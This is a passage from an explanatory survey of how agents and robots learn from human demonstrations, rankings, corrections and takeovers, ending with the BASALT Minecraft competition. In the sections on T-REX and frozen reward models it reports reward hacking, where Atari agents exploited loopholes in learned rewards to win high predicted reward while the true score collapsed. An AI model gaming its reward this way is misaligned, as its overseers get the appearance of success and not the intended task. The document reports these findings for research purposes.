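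The same problem appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. This expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned policy that ended up against one had no example of how to get over it and stayed stuck. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then supplied the correct action for that position. They eventually covered about 3,000 units of stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units.

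DAgger's gain was much smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In this task, a wrong guess changes only one part of the next input, the guess for the previous letter. This fits the explanation that DAgger helps most when the learner's mistakes change its later inputs.

DAgger requires the expert to stay available during training. A planning program can compute an action for any position, but a person has to choose steering angles for a kart that isn't responding to them. DAgger makes copying more reliable, but it doesn't give the learner a way to surpass the expert, because it still treats the expert's actions as correct.

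### Inferring a reward instead of copying actions

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy on it. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah hopes this will require fewer examples and generalise a little further than behavioural cloning. A commenter on his essay gave another advantage, using the example of a person who does X half the time and Y half the time, and a learner that can only reproduce X. A behavioural clone will do X half the time and a garbled version of Y the other half. A learner with an inferred reward can work out that X is good enough and always do it.

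Classic methods describe behaviour by a short list of features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Suppose a driver's trips average 6 miles of motorway, 2 miles of local road and 3 left turns. If a motorway mile causes the driver 1 unit of annoyance, a local mile 2 units and a left turn half a unit, the annoyance totals 11.5 units on an average trip. A learner whose routes have the same feature averages also averages 11.5 units, and it would tie with the driver under any other weights. Matching the demonstrator's averages in this way is called feature matching. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used inverse reinforcement learning to get close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own reward, even though their algorithm might never recover that reward.

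An agent might never recover the demonstrator's reward function, because the demonstrations don't determine it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is then optimal. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the best policy unchanged. A driver who always takes the motorway may want to save time or may dislike traffic lights, and if the motorway is better on both counts, an observer can't tell which from their trips. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, still calls inverse reinforcement learning inherently ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour.

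The choice among the candidate rewards hardly matters on familiar roads, because any of them will reproduce the driver's habits. But in a new city where the fastest road has the most traffic lights, they can lead to different routes.

Feature matching has a second ambiguity, which is that many different mixtures of routes can have the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved it by choosing the most evenly spread probability distribution that still matches the averages. When each action has a predictable result, this gives

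$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_{\text{path}})}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $f_{\text{path}}$ lists the path's features, $\theta$ lists their weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the choice formula from Jeon and colleagues with $\beta = 1$ and every path as an option, so the model can accommodate an occasional bad route.

The learner adjusts the weights until all the averages they predict match the driver's. If the driver averages 6 motorway miles and the current weights predict 4, the learner raises the weight on motorway miles.

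The formula also gives equally good routes equal probability. For example, if three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first road, the maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that treats each junction as a separate choice gives the two routes that share a road 25% each and the other 50%.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of sharp turns, and used the model to predict 7,403 trips from their start and end points. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival learning method. The lead over that rival was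 statistically significant but small.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents the maximum entropy principle as a way to break ties between reward functions. The principle keeps the learner from assuming preferences that the data don't support, but it adds no information about the driver. If motorway miles and fast miles always coincide in the data, the method can't determine which the driver cares about.

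### One value function for both reward and policy

The taxi model needed a complete road map and hand-chosen features. Later methods used neural networks and often trained a reward and a policy against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), one network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, while the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. This adversarial training tends to be unstable.

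Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced the two networks with a single one, at least for tasks with a fixed list of actions. It learns a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the long-run reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, plus a bonus for keeping later actions varied. The policy follows directly from $Q$, because the probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$. So does the reward:

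$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{a} \exp(Q(s,a))$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $V$ is the value of being in a state, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. If $Q$ is the current reward plus the value of what follows, subtracting that value leaves the current reward.

A driving agent that values braking at 2 and accelerating at 1 will brake 73% of the time. If braking always leads to a state where the two actions are worth 1 and 0, that state has a value of $\ln(e^1 + e^0) \approx 1.31$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the implied reward for braking is $2 - 0.9 \times 1.31 \approx 0.82$.

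IQ-Learn's training raises the implied rewards of the demonstrated steps and lowers the value of the starting states. Lowering the starting values stops the learner from assigning a high value to everything. Unlike behavioural cloning, which fits the action probabilities in each state separately, IQ-Learn links each state to the ones that follow it, so the agent can learn that an action is bad because of where it leads.

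Garg and colleagues report that on Atari games their method outperformed earlier ones by a factor of 3 to 7 with a third of the interaction. Their learned rewards also correlated strongly with the true rewards. The ambiguity problem remains, because the method gives a unique reward only once the researchers have chosen a regulariser, a penalty that favours some reward functions over others, and a different regulariser can give a different reward. The method also still trains the agent to match the expert's behaviour as closely as possible.

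### Ranking demonstrations to go beyond them

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. If the demonstrator plays badly, the learned reward favors bad play. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, which instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

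Suppose a player breaks 5, 15 and 30 blocks in three games of Breakout. All three games may be poor, but a reward model trained to rank them correctly can learn that breaking blocks is good. An agent trained on that reward would be rewarded for breaking more than 30 blocks, so it can outperform the demonstrator.

For Atari games, T-REX starts with 12 demonstrations, ranked from worst to best. It takes pairs of short clips from them, assumes that the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration is better, and fits a reward model with the same pairwise formula that Christiano and colleagues used. The PPO algorithm then trains a policy on this reward. Ranking 12 demonstrations takes at most 66 comparisons, and nobody has to answer questions during training. The method uses only what appears on the screen, so it doesn't need a record of which buttons the demonstrator pressed.

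Most of the demonstrations came from a partly trained agent instead of a person. Brown and colleagues saved copies of a PPO agent at various stages of training on the true reward, recorded a game from each, and ranked the games by their true score. In a second experiment, they kept the same games but paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to say which of two videos showed better play. They collected six answers per pair and took the majority vote. Each T-REX score below is the best of three training runs, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

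| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by people | Accuracy of people's rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

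T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when the demonstrations were ranked by true score, and in five when people ranked them. A form of behavioural cloning that works from video scored below the average demonstration in every game, and GAIL beat that average only in Space Invaders.

The best evidence comes from BeamRider, Breakout and Space Invaders, where the learned reward also tracked the true score well beyond the range of the demonstrations. In Qbert, the reward model was poor at predicting the true scores of games better than the demonstrations, and the agent scored well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained. In Pong, the reward model learned to give higher reward to long games without a clear winner, much like the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw.

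T-REX did well on two simulated robots and badly on a third. The best demonstration for the Hopper robot travelled 3.7 units, and T-REX learned to travel 15.1, close to the 15.9 of an agent trained on the true reward. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, the best demonstration travelled 12.5 units and T-REX travelled 46.9. For the four-legged Ant, T-REX travelled only 7.3 units when it learned from the better set of demonstrations, the best of which travelled 54.6.

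Brown and colleagues got similar results in most cases when they replaced explicit rankings of the robot demonstrations with the order in which the agent had produced them during training. Watching a learner practise may therefore be enough to infer its goal, provided it mostly improves.

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on demonstrations by novice human players, ranked by true score. T-REX improved on the best novice's score in Qbert (from 875 to 6,869), Space Invaders (from 470 to 1,092) and Video Pinball (from 4,210 to 20,000). It failed in Ms Pacman and in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero against the best novice's 2,600. Both games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals. None of these experiments combined human play with human rankings, which a task without a score would require.

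### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to get the agent started and comparisons to improve it. An expert game tester recorded three to nine games, or about 12 to 84 minutes of play, for each of nine Atari titles. The agent first learned to imitate these games, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of its own clips. During this second stage, an extra term in its training objective kept the value of the tester's actions above that of the alternatives. In some experiments, the system also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the tester's and marking the tester's as better.

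Six of the games also appeared in the 2017 experiments. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore, so an agent that acts at random rarely scores. The table shows the results with 6,800 simulated comparisons plus the automatic comparisons. For reference, it includes an agent that had the same demonstrations and saw the true reward. The last column shows how the agents with demonstrations performed relative to those that learned from comparisons alone.

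| Game | Tester's average | Demonstrations and learned reward | Demonstrations and true reward | Effect of adding demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | Not significant |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | Not significant |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | Harmful |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | Large benefit |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | Large benefit |
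| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | Not significant |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | Large benefit |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | Large benefit |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | Possibly harmful |

According to the paper's discussion of its results, adding comparisons to demonstrations beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, but the abstract claims this for only seven of the nine games. In six games, even the smallest number of comparisons, 1,133, was enough to beat imitation. In Private Eye, comparisons made the imitator much worse unless the system also added automatic comparisons. Agents without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

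Ibarz and colleagues describe their agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, but the agents were compared with only one tester, who averaged −8 in Pong and so usually lost to the game's built-in opponent. In the games where the tester was strong, the agents remained far behind. The strongest argument for the combined method is that it improves on weak imitation without a written reward. The *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) records that two of the three leading entries in that Minecraft competition drew on this method and on IQ-Learn.

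The demonstrations could also hold an agent back. When the researchers gradually phased out the term that favoured the tester's actions, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Imitation was sensitive to small visual differences, too. The researchers once blanked out the score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own games, which reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

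### Frozen reward models and wrong answers

To test the learned rewards separately, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game than with a reward model that kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

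In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. The agents had found loopholes, behaviours that earned high predicted reward but few or no points. Timing errors were one source of loopholes. The reward models matched the true reward well over long stretches of play but less precisely over short ones, and in some games an agent could exploit a slightly mistimed reward.

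As with the endless rallies in Pong, the remedy is for the teacher to keep comparing clips during training. This worked in all nine games, although scores sometimes dropped for a while before new comparisons corrected the reward model, especially when the teacher's answers contained mistakes. The remedy depends on the teacher seeing the behaviour and recognising that it's bad, which is easier in an Atari game than in many other tasks.

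Ibarz and colleagues measured the effect of mistakes by making the simulated teacher give wrong answers at various rates. At 5% to 10%, the range they observed in people, performance fell little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because rewards there are so rare that most pairs of clips tie, leaving few informative answers to outweigh a wrong one. T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of wrong pairs on the Hopper robot. Its Atari results suggest that success doesn't depend on the error rate alone, since rankings that were 63% accurate worked in BeamRider, while rankings that were 80% accurate failed in Pong.

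Random mistakes explain only part of why human teachers had trouble with Montezuma's Revenge. The teachers also penalised the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. More careful answers would reduce the random mistakes, but they would teach the agent even more reliably to avoid dying.

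## How do corrections teach a robot what a person wants?

People taught Atari agents to avoid dying by comparing clips after the event. Someone watching a robot work can respond sooner, by praising or scolding it as it moves, pushing its arm onto a better path, or taking over the controls. Praise and scolding only grade an action, while a push changes the robot's path and a takeover produces a recording of better actions. In some experiments, the person's signal was the only information the robot had about the goal. In others, the robot already had a separate signal for success, and corrections helped it succeed.

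### Praise and blame

In TAMER, a person watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assumed that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences. If the trainer scolds a car for turning towards a cliff, the car can learn that the turn was a mistake without falling off. TAMER therefore fits a model that predicts the trainer's response to each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't add up the rewards that might come later.

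The agent rarely needs to try actions at random, because each scolding lowers its prediction for an action until the prediction for another action is higher. A harder problem is that people take time to react. Knox and Stone used a task called Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed, and the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed that the trainer was responding to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If the trainer presses the key at the end of a step, the latest action gets none of the credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

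Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task couldn't program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Knox and Stone ran themselves reached about 30 after hundreds of games. But the best methods for Tetris clear hundreds of thousands of lines after a few thousand games. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, the five worst trainers produced agents that did somewhat worse than a well-tuned algorithm learning on its own.

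TAMER's advantage is therefore that it learns quickly at first. As in the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, the researchers set the goal. They told the trainers to aim for the game's own score.

### Approval depends on how well the agent is doing

TAMER works best if the same action always gets the same response. Knox and Stone suspected, but hadn't tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog and participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

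The participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green ones. They rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. For the first two rounds, one group saw a dog that walked straight through the green squares, another saw a dog that made a safe detour, and a third saw a dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog made the detour.

Everyone saw the same first step in that round. On average, people who had seen the bad dog gave that step 9.8, those who had seen the detour gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8. The average was positive only when the step improved on what people had seen before.

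MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH around this finding. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent currently does:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is again the long-run reward of an action, and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ under the agent's current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the agent always takes the best one, the middle action's advantage falls to −5 and it deserves blame. The best action's advantage shrinks from about 10 to 0, which fits the observation that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

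COACH puts the trainer's number $f$ where a policy gradient method would put the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The update changes the weights $\theta$ of the policy $\pi$ to make the action more likely if the feedback $f$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. If the feedback equals the advantage, repeated updates reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

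The dog experiment supports only part of this assumption. A dog that makes the detour every time is doing what it usually does, so the detour has an advantage of zero. The participants gave it −18.3, which wasn't significantly different from the rating given by people who had seen the dog get worse. Feedback clearly depends on the agent's current behaviour, but these participants seem to have compared the dog with the goal as well as with its own past.

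MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to do five things with a ball and a cylinder. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time to check that it worked. For one behaviour, the trainer used a method from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a large reward for the whole sequence. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

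TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several steps, partly because it kept forgetting what it had learned. It treats each response from the trainer as a new measurement of how good an action is. Suppose a burst of rewards adding up to 10 has taught the robot to stay still when it sees the ball. If the trainer later gives a single reward of 1 for doing so, TAMER lowers its prediction, because 1 is less than it predicted. When MacGlashan and colleagues set up a situation like this, the robot drove off after the trainer had rewarded it for staying. COACH instead makes an action more likely after any positive reward.

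The comparison shows that TAMER can forget in this way. It's weaker evidence about which method suits ordinary users, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who used the strategies COACH was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

Neither TAMER nor COACH gave the agent a separate success signal, so the agent learned everything it knew about the goal from the trainer. TAMER stores what the agent learns in a model of the trainer's approval. COACH only changes the policy, so it fits Shah's definition of narrow value learning more clearly than Christiano's.

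### Pushing a robot's arm

Robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. They give way safely, and when the person lets go, they resume what they were doing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that people often push a robot on purpose, because it's doing the task incorrectly. The push is then evidence about the objective the person has in mind.

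Suppose a robot arm carries a cup across a table along the path with the lowest cost. The cost is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table added up along the path. Bajcsy and colleagues introduced a simple way to learn the weights from pushes in 2017. The robot compares the path it had planned with the path as corrected by the person:

new weight = old weight + step size × (feature total on planned path − feature total on corrected path)

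Say the weight on height is 1.0, the planned path has a height total of 4.0, and the person pushes the arm down so that the total falls to 2.5. With a step size of 0.2, the new weight is

$$1.0 + 0.2 \times (4.0 - 2.5) = 1.3$$

The robot now penalizes height more, so it will plan lower paths. If the person had pushed the arm up instead, the total would have risen and the weight would have fallen.

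A single push usually changes several features at once. If pushing the cup down also brings it nearer to a laptop, and the total for closeness to the laptop rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the same rule lowers the weight on closeness by 0.1. The robot becomes slightly less careful about the laptop, although the person only meant to correct the cup's height. Losey and colleagues modified the learning to reduce these unintended changes. They report that learning from pushes improved task performance and people's satisfaction with the robot.

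In the cup example, the robot could already get the cup across the table, and the push changed its estimate of which routes the person prefers.

### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

The update can change only the weights of features that a programmer has supplied. Suppose the person pushes the cup sideways to keep it away from the laptop, but the robot has features only for the cup's height and tilt. If the push changes neither, the update is zero and the robot learns nothing. If the push also lowers the arm, the robot infers that height matters and carries cups lower from then on, even where there is no laptop. Further pushes of the same kind strengthen this mistaken inference.

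In 2020, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues worked on measuring this mismatch, which they called hypothesis space misspecification, meaning that the person's objective is not among those the robot can represent. The robot can use the choice formula from Jeon and colleagues to detect it, if it estimates the person's reliability $\beta$ instead of assuming it. Somebody who wanted the cup lower would have pushed it straight down, so a sideways push that lowers it by a centimetre looks like a poor choice whatever weights the robot gives to height and tilt.

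Suppose there are only two possible pushes and, even with the weights most favourable to the person's choice, the other push scores 2 units higher. The probability of the push the person chose is about 12% with $\beta = 1$ and 50% with $\beta = 0$. One such push favours $\beta = 0$ by about four to one, and three favour it by more than 70 to one. A low estimate of $\beta$ means the robot's features can't account for the person's behaviour, so the robot should hardly change its weights and could ask for help instead.

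This keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wants. The robot also can't tell a missing feature from a clumsy push, because both make the person's choices look unreliable.

### Taking over the controls

In HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, the person watches and takes control when the learner does badly, and the learner imitates what the person did. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use takeovers in reinforcement learning instead. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

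1. A person steers the robot arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The arm practises, and receives a reward when the classifier detects success.
4. If the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person briefly takes over with a 3D mouse. The system stores these steps both with the demonstrations and with the arm's own experience.

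The tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms, and flipping an object in a pan. The robots succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, though the true failure rate on each could still be as high as about 3%. Including computation and pauses, training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for fitting a timing belt around its pulleys, which took 6 hours. The total was just under 24 hours. The person had to supervise but steered the arm less and less as it improved.

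Imitation learning averaged a 49.7% success rate on the same tasks. For ten of them, Luo and colleagues used HG-DAgger with as many practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. Takeovers were impractical for flipping the object and for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so they trained the imitation policies on 200 demonstrations of flipping and 50 of the Jenga task. For the same reason, HIL-SERL learned the Jenga task without live corrections.

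On three tasks, the researchers also removed the human help from reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates.

| Training method | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, no human help | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The arm needed takeovers to succeed on the dashboard task, but not on flipping. In every case the classifier defined the goal, based on the examples of success and failure that the person had spent five minutes providing. The takeovers helped the arm find a way to reach that goal. HIL-SERL's finished policies were also faster than the imitators, at 5.4 seconds per attempt against 9.6, because the algorithm values earlier rewards more highly.

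Researchers still use the system for comparison. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, compares it with a newer way of using takeovers on five tasks with a real robot arm. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL and related methods for using reinforcement learning to learn the entire task and for not explicitly addressing visual robustness.

### Takeovers in a general-purpose robot model

The robotics company Physical Intelligence added takeovers to the training of a much larger model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and robots. They then had it practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

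People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. From these labels, a second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. If a robot usually needs 50 more steps to fold a shirt, and an action leaves it on course to finish in 40, that action has an advantage of 10. The system labelled each action in its data as having positive or negative advantage, and the model learned to produce both kinds. When the robot was running, the model was given the positive label so that it would produce the better kind. When a human expert took over, their actions always got the positive label, on the assumption that the expert was right.

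The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except a laundry task with many types of clothing, which the researchers scored on button-up shirts. On this task and on espresso, it completed more than twice as many successful attempts per hour as it had after learning from demonstrations but before practice, and it failed about half as often.

The robot practiced box assembly in two rounds, each with 600 attempts without human help and 360 in which an expert could take over. Experts spent at most roughly 120 hours watching across both rounds, assuming no supervised attempt ran longer than the ten minutes per box allowed in the evaluation. The number of boxes completed per hour doubled, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the takeovers from that of the robot's own practice.

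The robot also learned from practice alone. Two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, without takeovers, raised its successes per hour by 50%. In another test, raters counted a T-shirt as correctly folded only if its collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without takeovers, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

The collar test comes closest to teaching a preference, and it did so through the success labels. Amin and colleagues see takeovers mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions. They note that interrupting a robot is disruptive and that even experts can't reliably improve subtle qualities such as its overall speed.

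### Learning from takeovers without a success signal

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, gave the agent no reward or success signal. In their simulated driving task, the screen shows where the car will go over the next second if it continues its current action. The person takes over if that path leads to a crash or otherwise looks wrong.

Each takeover shows that the person prefers their own action $a^+$ to the agent's action $a^-$. The method assumes that this would also hold in the next few situations the car would have reached, and adds a comparison for each of them. It then adjusts the policy to reduce

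$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)^\beta}{\pi(a^+ \mid s)^\beta + \pi(a^- \mid s)^\beta}$$

This is the choice formula again, with the logarithm of the policy's probability in place of a reward. A second term makes the policy imitate the person's actions. Copying a correction further ahead covers more dangerous situations, but the correction becomes less likely to be right. For example, turning the wheel left may avoid a parked car now but cause a collision half a second later. Looking four steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds, worked best for driving.

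Five university students with driving licences trained the agents for 10,000 steps, which took about 12 minutes. The students controlled the car for 29% of those steps, or about three and a half minutes if the steps were evenly spaced. The trained agents completed 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best rival method and 95% for the people themselves. Behavioural cloning completed none, even with 20,000 steps of human driving.

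Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison, replacing the students with a trained neural network and using the same takeover rule for every method. Their method reached 80% after 6,000 steps, and the best rival reached 56% after 10,000, so the advantage doesn't come only from showing people the predicted path. The network also replaced people in two robot-arm tasks. All the experiments were simulated.

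The agent had no success signal, so it had to learn what to do from the person. In that sense it learned what the person preferred, though only as a policy, without a separate model of the goal. The researchers told the students to put safe driving first and then to guide the car towards their own driving style. The reported success rates measure whether the car arrived safely, which nearly every driver wants, so they can't show whether each student's car learned that student's style.

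## How well do agents perform Minecraft tasks that have no reward function?

In 2021 a group led by Rohin Shah started BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), a competition whose tasks, unlike simulated driving or Atari games, have no automatic check for success. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) described each of four tasks in a paragraph of English, supplied no reward function and left the scoring to human judges. The tasks take place in Minecraft, a video game whose players explore a landscape made of blocks, which they can dig up, carry and stack into buildings. The competition ran at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022.

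Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft because agents can make progress in the usual test environments without being told the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that doesn't play properly gets stuck or dies, so agents that receive no reward and only seek novelty tend to score well. In an experiment that the proposal cites, an agent controlling the Hopper robot received the same fixed reward at every step and still reached about a third of an expert's score. Staying upright for longer earned it more of both the fixed reward and the true one.

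An agent gets fewer hints about its goal from Minecraft, because the game carries on in much the same way whether a player builds a house, digs for gold or chases pigs. The agent has to find out from people which of these they want.

### Four tasks and the words that resist programming

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reprint the instructions that participants saw in 2022:

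- **Find a cave.** The agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a cave without digging down from the surface. It ends the attempt once it is inside one.
- **Make a waterfall.** The agent starts in the mountains with a bucket of water. It has five minutes to build a "beautiful" waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and take a "scenic picture". Minecraft has no camera, so whatever the agent is looking at when it ends the attempt counts as the picture.
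- **Build an animal pen.** The agent has five minutes to fence in at least two animals of the same kind next to a village house. The pen needs a gate and must not hold any other kind of animal, and the agent must not harm the village.
- **Build a house.** The agent has twelve minutes to build a house "in the style of the village", in an appropriate place and "without harming the village". It then turns around slowly to show the walls and roof.

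A program could check parts of these descriptions, such as how many animals are in the pen or whether the agent has emptied its bucket, but "beautiful" and "scenic" are matters of taste. To judge style, a program could compare the new house with its neighbours block by block. The closest match would not be the best house, though, because according to the instructions the organisers prefer slight deviations to an exact copy.

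Harm is hard to define in code because nobody can list every kind. The instructions give a few examples, such as taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. Most players would also object if an agent put its animal pen across somebody's front door, even though the instructions don't mention it.

Knowing when to stop is a separate difficulty for agents. People took about a minute on average to find a cave. At 20 steps per second, a typical recording contains about 1,200 steps, and only the last one ends the attempt. An agent that imitates the recordings therefore has very few examples of the decision to stop.

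### Ranking agents from pairs of videos

To compare two agents, the organisers ran both in the same Minecraft world and showed the videos side by side to a judge who had read the task description. The judge chose the better attempt or called it a draw. Shah and colleagues thought relying on human judges was unavoidable, because any other measure would probably need a formal specification, which the tasks were meant to lack. They accepted that judges might overlook something important or give too much weight to something trivial. They didn't see this as a major problem for the competition, because the participants' job was to satisfy the judges, even if the organisers cared about different things.

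A rating system called TrueSkill turned the verdicts into scores. Like the Elo system in chess, it raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, with larger changes when the result is surprising. TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain each rating is, so a new entrant's rating changes faster than an established one's. In 2022 the organisers used these uncertainty estimates to choose the pairs of videos whose comparison would reduce the uncertainty most.

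Each agent had a separate rating for each task. To combine them, the organisers converted a rating $x$ into

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating on that task and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. An agent's overall score is its average over the four tasks.

Suppose the ratings on the waterfall task average 25 with a standard deviation of 4. An agent rated 29 scores 1. On the house task, suppose every agent fails in much the same way, so the ratings again average 25 but the standard deviation is only 0.2. An agent rated 25.2 scores 0.2, because the organisers never divide by less than 1. Dividing by the standard deviation would have given it a score of 1 for a difference that is mostly noise.

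These scores measure an agent relative to the others in its group, so if every entrant improved by the same amount, no score would change. The *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* therefore warns against comparing scores from different years. For example, the team KAIROS won in 2021 with a score of 0.67 and got −0.36 in 2022. That drop doesn't show that its agents got worse, because the team used a different method in 2022 and faced different opponents, and the 2022 comparisons also included two expert human players.

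### The 2021 winners hardly used feedback

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. The organisers gave them recordings of people doing the tasks and a behavioural cloning agent as a baseline. Teams could use almost any method, except extracting extra data from the game. The organisers retrained the leading agents from the teams' code, allowing each team up to four days of computing and ten hours of feedback from human contractors. None of the top teams used the contractors.

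| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | Cloning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
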